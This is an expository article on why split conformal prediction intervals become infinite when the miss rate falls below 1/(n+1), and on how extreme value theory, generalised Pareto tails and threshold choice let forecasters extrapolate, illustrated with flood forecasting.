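# Extreme value theory for forecast intervals beyond the range of conformal prediction

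## Conformal prediction intervals and the miss rate at which they become infinite

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future observation with a stated probability. For example, a flood forecaster may need to find a level that tomorrow's river flow will exceed with probability at most 1 in 10,000. The range from zero up to that level is a prediction interval. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in the late 1990s, builds such intervals from the errors of past forecasts. It needs only weak assumptions about how the errors arise, and it has become a popular way to attach margins of error to machine learning predictions. However, with n past errors, the interval becomes infinite once the permitted probability of a miss falls below 1/(n + 1). The flood forecaster therefore needs at least 9,999 past errors, or a little over 27 years of daily forecasts.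 Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large observations, can give a finite interval from a shorter record, but only by assuming something about the distribution beyond the data.

The coverage of an interval is the probability that the future observation falls inside it. The miss rate α is the probability the forecaster allows for the observation to fall outside it, so the required coverage is 1 − α. A quantile is the value that a random quantity stays below with a given probability. The flood forecaster wants the 0.9999 quantile of tomorrow's flow, or a value safely above it.

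Demands for very high coverage are fairly common. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives as examples flood protection for cities and energy infrastructure, and the financial reserves of banks and insurers. Regulators in these fields often want such coverage, and sometimes the law requires it.

### Split conformal prediction

The version of the method that practitioners use most is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out for any forecasting model whatever. For an upper limit on river flow it goes like this:

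1. Fit the model to one part of the record, and then leave it alone.
2. Take n other past cases, the calibration set, and give each one a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly the observation disagrees with its forecast. Here the natural score is the observed flow minus the forecast flow, so a large positive score marks a day when the model forecast far too little water.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and pick the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Add that score to tomorrow's forecast.

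If the model forecasts 300 cubic metres per second for tomorrow and the chosen score is 140, the limit is 440.

The forecaster is free to define the score. Using the absolute error gives an interval that extends equally far above and below the forecast. Dividing the error by an estimate of the current noise gives an interval that widens on uncertain days. For floods, Pasche and colleagues start from a model that already estimates the 1 − α quantile of the flow under current conditions. Their score is the observed flow minus that estimate, and the chosen score then corrects the estimate up or down. All these scores give the same coverage guarantee, but the intervals differ in width, and a poor model produces wide ones.

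The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the past and future cases would leave their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent. Exchangeability is therefore somewhat weaker than the usual assumption of independent draws from a single distribution. River records fit this assumption imperfectly, because large errors cluster in wet spells and a catchment can change over the decades. We assume exchangeability for now because the limit at 1/(n + 1) appears even when the assumption holds perfectly.

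The proof uses the n calibration scores and the new day's unobserved score. For simplicity, we assume that no two are equal. Under exchangeability, every ordering of these n + 1 scores is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It therefore has rank k or lower with probability k/(n + 1).

The new score has rank k or lower in the combined list exactly when at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, which means that it does not exceed the k-th smallest calibration score. The interval therefore contains the new observation exactly when the new score has rank k or lower. This has probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Ties can only raise the coverage.

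This argument uses only the order of the scores, not their size, so it works for any distribution. But the order of n + 1 scores yields only probabilities that are multiples of 1/(n + 1), so the method cannot give a finite interval for a miss rate below 1/(n + 1).

### Coverage on average and coverage today

The probability in this proof is an average over the calibration set and the new day's conditions and flow. Statisticians call this guarantee marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the stronger property that the interval contains the new day's flow with probability 1 − α given what the forecaster knows about that day.

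The difference between the average miss rate and the miss rate in particular conditions matters for floods. Suppose that heavy rain falls on one day in a hundred. A limit with an average miss rate of 1 in 10,000 could have a miss rate of 1 in 100 on days of heavy rain, when people most need the forecast, and almost zero on other days. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, make the same point with a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but might be right for none of the patients under 25.

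Asking for conditional coverage instead requires assumptions about the distribution. Barber and colleagues restate a result of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman that if a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every value of a continuous predictor. They then consider a compromise that requires coverage within every group of cases that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A forecaster can achieve this by lowering the marginal miss rate from α to αδ, and they prove that no method does essentially better than this crude solution. For the flood forecaster, protecting every group that makes up at least a tenth of days would mean a marginal miss rate of 1 in 100,000, which requires 99,999 calibration errors, or about 274 years of daily errors.

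In practice, conditional coverage depends on the model. Pasche and colleagues note that the better the initial quantile estimates, the closer the final interval comes to the right coverage under each set of conditions. The rest of this section concerns the marginal guarantee, which is easier to achieve.

### A thousand past errors

When n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the formula gives 1,001 × 0.99 = 990.99, so the forecaster uses the 991st smallest score. At α = 0.001 it gives 999.999, which rounds up to 1,000, so the forecaster uses the largest error on record. At α = 0.0005 it gives 1,000.4995, which rounds up to 1,001, but there are only 1,000 scores.

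By convention, the missing score is plus infinity. Pasche and colleagues describe an equivalent construction that adds a point at infinity to the calibration scores and takes the ordinary quantile of the enlarged list. Either way, the interval contains every possible flow, so the coverage guarantee holds trivially but the forecast is worthless.

With n = 1,000, the interval becomes infinite when α falls below 1/1,001, which is slightly less than 0.001. Here n counts only the calibration set. A forecaster with 2,000 past days who uses half of them to fit the model has n = 1,000, so the interval can be infinite even at miss rates that don't seem extreme for the full record.

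Problems start before the interval becomes infinite. For a given calibration set, the interval's true miss rate may differ from α, because it depends on which thousand errors the forecaster happened to collect. For independent observations with continuously distributed scores, the true miss rate follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters n + 1 − k and k. With the maximum of 1,000 scores, this is Beta(1, 1000). Its mean is 1/1,001, as the guarantee requires, but its standard deviation is almost as large.

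The true miss rate exceeds 0.002 only if all 1,000 calibration scores fall below the 0.998 quantile of the score distribution, which has probability 0.998^1000, or 13.5%. The same reasoning with binomial probabilities gives the other rows below.

| Permitted miss rate α | Score used (n = 1,000) | True miss rate follows | Chance that it exceeds 2α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 991st | Beta(10, 991) | 0.5% |
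| 0.005 | 996th | Beta(5, 996) | 2.9% |
| 0.002 | 999th | Beta(2, 999) | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | 1,000th (the maximum) | Beta(1, 1000) | 13.5% |
| 0.0005 | none | the interval is infinite | – |

So a forecaster working at α = 0.001 has about a 1 in 7 chance of issuing limits that fail more than twice as often as intended, and a 1 in 20 chance of a true miss rate above 0.003, and could not tell from the data that either had happened.

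The limit itself is just as unsteady. If the chance of an error larger than x falls off as 1/x³, a fairly heavy tail, the 95th percentile of the largest of 1,000 such errors is nearly four times the 5th. Two agencies with the same model and river but different calibration years could therefore publish very different margins of safety.

*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023) studies how the true miss rate varies from one data set to another. It quotes a bound due to Vovk for split conformal prediction, which states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate is no more than α + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)). This bound is useful at ordinary miss rates but nearly useless at small ones, because the added term does not shrink with α. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 that term is 0.039, so for α = 0.001 the bound allows a true miss rate about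 forty times the target. The beta distribution gives a much tighter limit of 0.003, so it is the better choice at these miss rates.

### Tolerance limits from the 1940s

This mathematics goes back to at least 1941, when the statistician Samuel Wilks asked how large a sample a manufacturer needs for the range between two of the sample's ranked values to contain, say, 99% of future output. Bian and Barber trace guarantees about a particular data set to that work and to Abraham Wald's 1943 extension. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) treats split conformal prediction as a version of Wilks's tolerance limits that takes account of predictors. It also proves that when scores can tie, coverage given the calibration set is at least as good as the beta distribution implies.

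A tolerance limit is specified by the share of the population it should cover and the confidence that it does so. If the limit is the largest of N observations, the confidence that it covers at least a share γ is 1 − γ^N. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, apply this formula to computer simulations of installations such as nuclear power plants, where each run takes a lot of computation. Covering at least 95% of outcomes with 95% confidence takes 59 runs. By the same formula, a flood forecaster who wants a miss rate of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence needs 2,995 calibration errors. A miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 errors, or 82 years of daily forecasts. Conformal prediction guarantees that rate only on average, so it needs only the 9,999 errors mentioned at the start.

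A sample of n observations divides the number line into n + 1 pieces, including one below the minimum and one above the maximum. For continuous data, the probability in each piece follows the same Beta(1, n) distribution, with an average of 1/(n + 1). This holds even for the piece above the maximum, which is infinitely long. *The Building Blocks of Classical Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing Procedures* (2025) traces the idea from Wilks in 1942 through Wald to John Tukey, who named the pieces "statistically equivalent blocks" in 1947. A forecaster who ends the interval at the largest observation leaves the piece above it uncovered, and the ranks give no way to divide that piece's probability into smaller parts.

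### Two tails need two ranks

A flood forecaster can ignore the lower end of the interval, but an investor or a doctor often needs both ends. There are two ways to build a two-sided interval, and the intervals they produce become infinite at different miss rates.

If the score is the absolute error, errors in both directions go into a single list, and one rank from that list sets the interval's width. The interval is finite as long as α is at least 1/(n + 1). But the guarantee covers only the total miss rate, so all the misses could fall on the same side.

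Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, object to this on practical grounds. An investor fears large losses far more than large gains, and a doctor monitoring a patient with high blood pressure after surgery worries mainly about spikes. They therefore compute an upper and a lower limit, each with its own miss rate, and keep the range between them. The rank argument applies to each limit separately, and the total miss rate is at most the sum of the two. In their simulations, the misses were divided between the two sides more nearly as intended than with ordinary two-sided intervals, and the improvement mattered most for skewed data.

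Guaranteeing each side of the interval separately requires a second rank. Wang (2026), in *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals*, points out that each limit is finite only if its own miss rate is at least 1/(n + 1), so the total miss rate must be at least 2/(n + 1) for both limits to be finite. With 1,000 calibration errors, this minimum is 0.001998. At α = 0.001, the absolute-error interval is still finite, but any interval with a separate guarantee for each side has at least one infinite end.

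Above that floor, the forecaster must choose how to divide α between the tails. The usual choice is half each, but Wang shows that this can make the interval longer than necessary. Suppose the upper tail is heavy, so that the value exceeded with a small probability s grows like s^(−ξ) as s shrinks. A larger shape parameter ξ means a heavier tail. Halving the miss rate of the upper limit then multiplies that limit by 2^ξ. If the lower tail is short by comparison, giving the lower limit a tiny miss rate lengthens the interval only slightly and leaves nearly all of α for the upper limit. The equal split then produces an interval about 2^ξ times as long as the shortest one, which is 41% longer at ξ = 0.5.

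Splitting α unequally shortens the interval less when both tails are heavy. Let c be the share of α that goes to the upper tail, and γ the scale of the lower tail relative to the upper. The interval's length is proportional to c^(−ξ) + γ(1 − c)^(−ξ), which is smallest when c = 1/(1 + γ^(1/(ξ+1))). With ξ = 0.5 and a lower tail one fifth the scale of the upper, the shortest interval gives about 75% of α to the upper tail, and an equal split makes the interval only about 9% longer.

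Wang requires the forecaster to choose the division without looking at the calibration set, because a choice tuned to the calibration scores would treat them differently from the new score and invalidate the rank argument. The forecaster can use a separate selection sample to make the choice.

These formulas describe large samples with many calibration scores in each tail, so they help little near the limit. For 1,000 errors and α = 0.01, an equal split uses the 996th score on each side. Moving as much of α as possible to the upper tail uses the 992nd score for the upper side and the most extreme error for the lower side. This shortens the upper side a little but makes the lower endpoint depend on a single observation.

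### Why no distribution-free method escapes

Full conformal prediction makes better use of the data by using every observation for both fitting and calibration, refitting the model for each candidate value of the new observation. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that it still returns the whole range of possible values once the required rank exceeds n, which happens when the miss rate is below 1/(n + 1).

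An old theorem suggests the same conclusion. Pál and Makai credit Herbert Robbins with a proof, published in 1944, that distribution-free tolerance limits can only be ranked values of the sample. "Distribution-free" here means that the probability distribution of the coverage is the same whatever population the data come from. The outermost ranked value is the maximum, and its average miss rate is 1/(n + 1). But a conformal guarantee requires only that coverage be at least 1 − α for every population, and lets it vary above that level. Robbins's theorem therefore leaves open whether some rule that is not a ranked value could meet this looser requirement with a smaller miss rate.

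When the target miss rate is low enough relative to n, no rule that computes a finite upper limit from n observations can guarantee that rate for every river. For any such rule, one can construct a hypothetical river whose next observation exceeds the limit more often than the target allows.

We start with some flow a₁ and apply the rule to a sample in which all n observations equal a₁. We then choose a second flow a₂ larger than both a₁ and the resulting limit. There are finitely many samples of n observations made up of a₁ and a₂, and the rule gives a finite limit for each, so we can choose a₃ above all of these limits. We continue until we have K flows, each larger than every limit that the rule can produce from the flows before it. Finally, we suppose that the river's flow each day is equally likely to be any of the K flows, independently of other days.

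If the new flow is strictly larger than all n earlier ones, the rule computed its limit from smaller flows only, so by construction the new flow lies above the limit and is a miss. When K, the number of possible flows, is very large, ties are rare and the new flow is strictly larger than all earlier ones with probability close to 1/(n + 1). More exactly, the miss rate is at least 1/(n + 1) times 1 − n(n + 1)/(2K). With n = 1,000 and K equal to one billion, this lower bound is 0.0009985, while 1/(n + 1) is 0.000999. So no rule that always gives a finite limit can guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) for every distribution.

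The limit also holds for continuous flows, because spreading each of the K values over a narrow band changes the miss rate by an arbitrarily small amount. Adding rainfall, snow depth or the output of a good model as inputs does not remove it either, because a guarantee for every distribution has to cover rivers about which those inputs carry no information. In this argument, n counts all the observations that the rule uses, including those used to fit the model. The limit for split conformal prediction depends only on the size of the calibration set, so its intervals become infinite at a somewhat higher miss rate. With half the record in the calibration set, a distribution-free replacement could lower that miss rate by at most a factor of about two.

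The word "always" allows an exception, but not one that would be useful for designing a flood wall, for example. A forecaster with 1,000 past errors could announce an infinite limit at random with probability 0.4995 and otherwise use the largest past error. The average miss rate would then be exactly 0.0005.

A hydrologist could fairly object that real rivers don't behave like the one in this argument, whose possible flows are spaced so widely that each can be far larger than the one before. That objection is a claim about the distribution of flows, so anyone who makes it gives up the distribution-free guarantee in exchange for something that might be more useful.

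A known physical ceiling on the flow would be enough to make the interval finite, since the forecaster could use it as the upper limit, but it would usually be far too high to guide any decision. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar dependence in a related problem, where a distribution-free interval for an average has infinite expected length without a known bound on the observations. Extreme value theory doesn't need a known ceiling. It assumes that the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. In extreme conformal prediction, Pasche and colleagues fit that family to the largest calibration scores and use the fitted curve to estimate the missing score.

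## The assumption about the tail that permits extrapolation

An interval that takes its missing score from a fitted curve rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The future case comes from the same distribution as the past ones.
2. That distribution lies in a domain of attraction. Roughly, this means that the amounts by which observations exceed a threshold approach a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD) as the threshold rises.
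3. The forecaster's threshold is high enough for this limit to be a good approximation.
4. The interval allows for error in the estimated parameters.

If all four premises hold, the interval should miss about as often as the forecaster intends. Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, which already implies the first premise. The second premise makes extrapolation possible. It applies to the quantity the forecaster extrapolates, X, which is either the river flow itself or, in extreme conformal prediction, the nonconformity score.

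### Two limit theorems

The older theorem concerns the largest of n independent draws, such as the highest flow in a year. According to Smith and Weissman's *Extreme Values*, Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett identified the possible limiting distributions in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko gave the first rigorous proof in 1943.

As n grows, the maximum M simply creeps towards the upper end of the distribution, which tells a forecaster little. So the theorem rescales it, subtracting a constant bₙ and dividing by a constant aₙ. Suppose that for some choice of these constants the distribution of (M − bₙ)/aₙ settles down to a limit that is not a single point. Then the limit must be a generalised extreme value distribution (GEV), which has the form

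G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/ψ]^(−1/ξ)}.

Here μ sets the location, ψ the scale and ξ the shape, and a negative value in the square brackets is replaced by zero. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp{−e^(−(x − μ)/ψ)}.

So few limits are possible because the highest flow in 1,000 days is also the highest of ten 100-day maxima. If the maxima of both block lengths nearly follow the limiting distribution G, then the largest of ten draws from G must also follow G, apart from a shift and a stretch. Each further tenfold increase in block length must stretch the distribution by the same factor, 10^ξ. Only the GEV family has this property.

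The second theorem, due to James Pickands and to Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan in the mid-1970s, concerns exceedances of a threshold u. If the excess X − u, rescaled to suit the threshold, approaches a limit as u rises towards the top of the distribution, then the limit is a GPD. For a high threshold, this gives the approximation

P(X − u > y given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. The scale σ depends on the threshold, but ξ does not.

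Pickands proved that the GEV limit exists exactly when the GPD limit does, with the same ξ. The largest of n draws stays below x when none exceeds x. For high x, this has probability of about exp{−n P(X > x)}. Comparing this with the GEV formula shows that n P(X > x) is close to [1 + ξ(x − μ)/ψ]^(−1/ξ). Dividing this expression at x = u + y by its value at x = u cancels n and leaves the GPD, with σ = ψ + ξ(u − μ).

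The domain of attraction for a given ξ is the set of distributions for which these limits exist with that ξ. A forecaster with daily errors would usually fit the GPD, because block maxima waste data. Coles (2001) notes in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* that the second-largest event of one year may be bigger than the largest of another, but an analysis of annual maxima leaves it out. Both theorems in their basic form assume independent draws, but daily flows are dependent. Coles credits Leadbetter, Lindgren and Rootzén with extending the theory to stationary sequences, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time.

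Both theorems are conditional. They identify the limit if there is one, but do not establish that there is one.

### What the shape parameter means

When ξ is positive, the chance of exceeding x falls off roughly as x^(−1/ξ), and the distribution has no upper limit. The errors in the previous section whose tail fell off as 1/x³ have ξ = 1/3. Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/ν, as *Nonparametric Tests of Tail Behavior in Stochastic Frontier Models* (2020) notes. The variance is infinite when ξ ≥ 1/2, and the mean is infinite too when ξ ≥ 1. Insurance losses often look heavy-tailed. Smith and Weissman describe 393 claims by a multinational oil company, of which the largest made up 26% of the total and the ten largest 55%.

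When ξ = 0, the excesses follow an exponential distribution in the limit. This case includes the exponential, gamma, normal and lognormal distributions, although a lognormal variable can produce far larger extremes than a normal one. It also includes some distributions with a finite upper limit, as Valiquette, Toulemonde and colleagues (2023) note in *Asymptotic tail properties of Poisson mixture distributions*, so ξ = 0 does not by itself mean that X can be arbitrarily large.

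A negative ξ implies a finite upper limit, which for the fitted GPD is u − σ/ξ. For example, ξ is −1 for the uniform distribution and −1/2 for the triangular distribution.

### From the tail curve to a forecast limit

Let p₀ be the probability that X passes the threshold u. Above the threshold, the GPD gives

P(X > x) = p₀[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

The forecaster wants the level x that X exceeds with some much smaller probability p. Setting the right-hand side equal to p and raising both sides to the power −ξ gives 1 + ξ(x − u)/σ = (p₀/p)^ξ, and therefore

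x = u + (σ/ξ)[(p₀/p)^ξ − 1].

When ξ = 0, this becomes u + σ log(p₀/p). *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) gives the same formula and describes how to apply it to data. The forecaster sets u to one of the ranked observations, estimates p₀ as the share of the sample above u, and fits σ and ξ to the excesses.

Suppose u = 10, σ = 2 and p₀ = 0.05, so about 50 of 1,000 past errors exceed the threshold. The table shows the resulting levels for three values of ξ.

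| Probability p of exceeding the level | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| 0.001 | 15.4 | 17.8 | 21.9 |
| 0.0001 | 17.1 | 22.4 | 34.7 |
| 0.00001 | 18.2 | 27.0 | 54.9 |

At p = 0.01, where about ten of the 1,000 errors lie above the level, the three curves differ by only 1. At p = 0.0001, the highest curve is twice the lowest. With ξ = −0.2, the fitted upper limit is 20, so the forecast can't exceed 20 however small the miss rate. Some recent heatwaves have exceeded fitted limits like this one.

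Beyond the range of the data, the estimate depends much more on ξ than on the other inputs. Starting from ξ = 0, raising ξ to 0.1 increases the 1-in-10,000 level by 4.8, whereas raising σ by 10% increases it by 1.2 and raising p₀ by 10% increases it by 0.2.

The columns also show the pattern that the premise requires. With ξ = 0, each tenfold cut in p adds the same 4.6 to the level. Otherwise, each cut adds 10^ξ times as much as the one before, which is about 1.58 times as much for ξ = 0.2 and about 0.63 times as much for ξ = −0.2. A distribution lies in a domain of attraction exactly when this pattern holds in the limit as p approaches 0, for cuts by any fixed factor.

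Observations nearer the middle of the distribution give little information about ξ. *Extremes Overview*, a set of lecture slides, compares the normal distribution with a version of the t distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, for which ξ = 0.05. The probability of a value beyond ±2 differs by about 1% between them. The probability of a value beyond ±3 is 1.7 times as large for the t distribution, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about five such values instead of three, and the probability of a value beyond ±7 is about 130,000 times as large.

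### Distributions outside every domain of attraction

Counts are the most common exception. Valiquette and colleagues cite Anderson's 1970 result that a distribution on the whole numbers can lie in a domain of attraction only if P(X > n + 1)/P(X > n) approaches 1 as n grows. This ratio is a constant below 1 for a geometric distribution and falls to zero for a Poisson distribution, so neither has a GPD limit.

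Anderson showed that for large n the largest of n Poisson counts is almost certain to be one of two neighbouring integers, so no shifting and rescaling can give it a smooth limiting distribution. When the mean is 1, the largest of 1,000 counts is 5 or 6 and the largest of a million is 8 or 9, each with probability about 89%.

The geometric case is much less worrying. Rounding an exponential variable down to a whole number gives a geometric one, so a forecaster who knows the exponential curve and ignores the rounding is wrong by less than one count. Valiquette and colleagues describe the geometric and negative binomial distributions as "close" to the domain with ξ = 0. Discreteness matters when one unit is large compared with the spread of the tail. Recording an exponential-tailed flow to the nearest cubic metre also takes it out of every domain of attraction, but the rounding is too small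 to matter in flood forecasting.

Log-Pareto tails are a more serious exception. They fall off as a power of log x rather than a power of x, which makes them heavier than any GPD. Cormann (2009), in *When the POT–approach fails*, shows how one can arise from ordinary heavy tails. In a simple version of the example, X has the Pareto tail (1 + x)^(−a) on any given day, but a varies between days, following an exponential distribution with mean 1. Averaging over all days gives

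P(X > x) = 1/[1 + log(1 + x)].

X then exceeds about 8,100 one time in 10 and about 10^43 one time in 100. These values are unrealistic for a river, and they come from days when a is almost zero. If a has a positive minimum a*, the mixture does lie in a domain of attraction, with ξ = 1/a*, even if a rarely comes near a*.

The example still matters for conformal scores, because a calibration set pools errors from quiet and stormy days. According to Cormann, a forecaster who observes the condition behind *a* can model the tail separately for each condition, while one who does not must consider distributions other than the GPD. Statisticians have considered such tails when analyzing real data. *A test procedure for detecting super-heavy tails* (2009) includes an application to telecommunications, and *Generalizing the Pareto to the log-Pareto model and statistical inference* (2011) fits a log-Pareto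 family to biological and internet data.

The last exception is a tail that never settles down. Smith and Weissman remark that continuous distributions outside every domain are "hard to construct", and give as one example a distribution for which, at large x,

P(X > x) = [1 + δ sin(log x)]/x.

With δ = 0.5, the value of ξ implied by this tail's local steepness varies between about 0.63 and 2.4, repeating each time x grows by a factor of 535. A forecaster who fitted a GPD to one part of the cycle would extrapolate with a value of ξ that soon stopped being correct.

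Oscillating tails also arise from a very simple process. Kern and Sterk (2026), in *Max-semistable extremal behavior of AR(1)-processes connected with Bernoulli convolutions*, study a quantity that keeps a fraction β of its value at each step and then gains either 1 − β, with probability q, or nothing. In the long run it stays between 0 and 1. To finish a step within a small distance βy of 1, it must gain on that step and must have been within y of 1 beforehand. Multiplying the distance by β therefore multiplies the probability of being that close to 1 by exactly q. This relation fixes the tail only at distances separated by factors of β, and between them the tail can take many forms.

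When β = 1/3 and q = 1/2, for example, the chance of being within y of 1 is 1/2 for every y from 1/3 to 2/3, and 1/4 for every y from 1/9 to 2/9. These steps continue as y approaches 0, and the rescaled maximum converges only along sample sizes that grow geometrically. When β = 1/2 and q = 1/2, the long-run distribution is uniform and ξ = −1. So the same mechanism can satisfy or violate the assumption depending on β. Shocks with only two possible sizes are an idealisation, and it is unclear how often anything like this affects real forecasts.

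### What a forecaster could know about the process

Let f be the density of X and define φ(x) = P(X > x)/f(x). Richard von Mises showed that if the slope of φ converges to a value ξ as x approaches the upper end of the distribution, then X lies in the domain of attraction with that ξ. For an exponential variable, φ is constant, so the slope is zero. For a tail of the form x^(−a), φ is x/a and the slope is 1/a. In the oscillating example, the slope never converges. A forecaster therefore needs some reason to believe that the slope converges, even though much of the relevant range lies beyond the data.

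Sometimes the mechanism that generates the data gives a reason for the assumption. For example, if excesses are exponential under any fixed weather conditions, and their rate varies with the conditions according to a gamma distribution with shape k, then the excesses over all conditions follow a GPD exactly, with ξ = 1/k. Valiquette and colleagues study Poisson counts whose underlying rate is itself random. If the rate has a heavy tail (ξ > 0), the counts also lie in a domain of attraction with positive ξ. If the rate follows a gamma distribution, the counts are only close to the ξ = 0 domain. If the rate has negative ξ, and therefore a finite upper limit, the counts behave like ordinary Poisson counts. An insurer who understood what drives the rate of claims would therefore have evidence about the tail assumption.

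Physical limits are only a limited guide to the shape of the tail. A catchment can hold only so much water, which rules out a positive ξ in the strict limit. However, the flow that occurs one day in 10,000 may be so far below the physical maximum that a curve with positive ξ describes that part of the tail better. The existence of a maximum also does not determine how the probability falls off as the flow approaches it.

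The tail assumption is probably harder to justify for nonconformity scores. A hydrologist may know a lot about how floods form, but the score is the error of a forecasting model, and its tail depends on how that model behaves in conditions that are rare in its training data. There is little theory about the largest errors of a neural network.

Most users therefore rely on a general argument. Smith and Weissman write that "nearly all continuous distributions" are in some domain of attraction in practice, and Engelke and colleagues make a similar claim about well-known distributions. This is true, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the well-known distributions are mostly smooth formulas that statisticians chose for convenience, and real data need not follow any of them.

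Coles says the method assumes that the underlying process is "sufficiently smooth" for extrapolation, and concedes that there is no simple answer to critics who call this a leap of faith. Coles's defence is that engineers and insurers have to extrapolate anyway, and that a method with some rationale is better than one with none. That seems a good reason to prefer a GPD to an arbitrary curve, but it is much weaker support for believing that a particular estimate of the 1-in-10,000 level is accurate.

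Coles also wrote in 2001 that nobody had proposed a more credible alternative. *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles* (de Valk, 2013) has since explored an alternative, which assumes that the logarithm of the quantile behaves regularly as the logarithm of 1/p grows. This assumption covers the normal and lognormal distributions and some tails too heavy for any GPD, but excludes distributions with negative ξ. It is still an assumption about the unseen tail, so a forecaster has to choose between the two on similar grounds.

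### The order of cases and the form of the tail

Exchangeability concerns the order of the cases and allows their distribution to have any form. A forecaster can look for evidence against it in past data, for example by checking whether errors cluster or grow over time. The domain-of-attraction premise instead concerns the form of the distribution in a region where the forecaster may have no observations.

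Neither assumption implies the other. A river whose floods grow from decade to decade could have ξ = 0.1 in every year and still violate exchangeability. The hypothetical river in the previous section, whose flow is equally likely to take any of K widely spaced values, satisfies exchangeability, but its flow distribution lies in no domain of attraction. In a long enough record, the maximum is almost certain to equal the largest of the K values, and no rescaling makes the distribution of the maximum converge to a GEV.

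The domain-of-attraction premise excludes the kind of river for which every distribution-free rule failed, but only because that river's flows are discrete. If each flow is instead spread evenly over a narrow band, the distribution is uniform at its upper end and so lies in the domain of attraction with ξ = −1, yet finite limits still fail in the same way. So even a forecaster who is certain of the second premise cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) from that premise and independent draws alone.

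A limit theorem describes the tail as the threshold rises with the ratio p₀/p held fixed, but a forecaster has one threshold and wants a p far below p₀. De Valk calls the existence of the limit alone "of limited value" for levels that a sample of n is unlikely to reach. Even for a normal distribution, the ξ = 0 formula overstates the distance from the threshold to the target when the target probability is the square of the threshold probability, such as 0.0001 for 0.01. The overstatement approaches about 21% of the true distance as the threshold rises.

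For the river with K bands, the GPD is accurate only when the threshold lies inside the top band. If K is one billion, the flow reaches that band on one day in a billion. To exclude such a river, the forecaster has to assume that the tail follows its limiting form at a threshold within the range of the data.

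## How high the threshold must be, and why no finite sample can settle it

Choosing a threshold means choosing k, the number of past errors above it. With 1,000 errors, k = 50 puts the threshold near the 95th percentile and k = 200 puts it near the 80th. When k is small, the estimate of ξ has a high variance because it depends heavily on which large errors are in the sample. A large k biases the estimate, because many of the exceedances come from a part of the distribution that does not yet resemble a GPD, so the estimate tends to be wrong in the same direction in every sample.

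The variance is easy to calculate. If the excesses follow a GPD exactly, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.14 for ξ = 0 and k = 50. In the earlier example with u = 10, σ = 2 and ξ = 0, the 1-in-10,000 level was 22.4. Changing ξ by one standard error moves that level up to 29.8 or down to 18.3. Halving the standard error requires k = 200, and the extra 150 exceedances must come from between the 80th and 95th percentiles. How much bias they add depends on the true tail, which the forecaster doesn't know.

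### Choosing a threshold in practice

The usual diagnostic is a parameter stability plot. The forecaster fits the GPD at many thresholds, plots the estimates of ξ, and looks for the lowest threshold above which they stay level apart from sampling noise. Other methods test how well the GPD fits at each threshold, or add parameters that describe the data below the threshold. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 procedures and note that analysts often ignore the uncertainty in the threshold once they have chosen it.

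These diagnostics leave a lot to judgment. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan, 2016) applies them to the peak wave heights of 315 storms in the Gulf of Mexico, which physical models had reconstructed from weather records. One diagnostic tests, for each threshold, whether ξ is constant above it. Accepting the lowest threshold that passes at the 5% level gives roughly the 10th percentile of the data. Choosing the threshold where the p-value rises sharply, an equally common way to read the same results, gives roughly the 55th.

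Northrop and colleagues propose choosing thresholds by how well they predict large observations. Their method works like this:

1. Pick a range of candidate thresholds, and use the highest of them as a validation threshold.
2. For each candidate, leave out one observation, fit the tail model to the rest, and record the probability density that the model gives to the missing observation. Only the part of the forecast above the validation threshold counts in detail. For a smaller observation, the score uses just the probability of falling below that threshold.
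3. Repeat for every observation and add up the logarithms of these densities.
4. Either use the candidate with the highest total, or average the forecasts from all the candidates, giving more weight to those with higher totals.

The forecasts in step 2 average over many plausible parameter values because a single fitted curve with negative ξ can give zero density to the largest observation when that observation is left out, and one such zero would disqualify the threshold.

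They tested the method on 1,000 simulated samples of 500 observations from each of three distributions. For exponential data, where the GPD is exact at every threshold, averaging did about as well as the best single threshold. For the second distribution, the GPD was exact only above the 75th percentile, but the method most often favored the 70th, which adds a small bias but uses more data. For normal data, averaging underestimated extreme levels more than a fixed threshold at the 90th percentile did, but its estimates varied much less from sample to sample.

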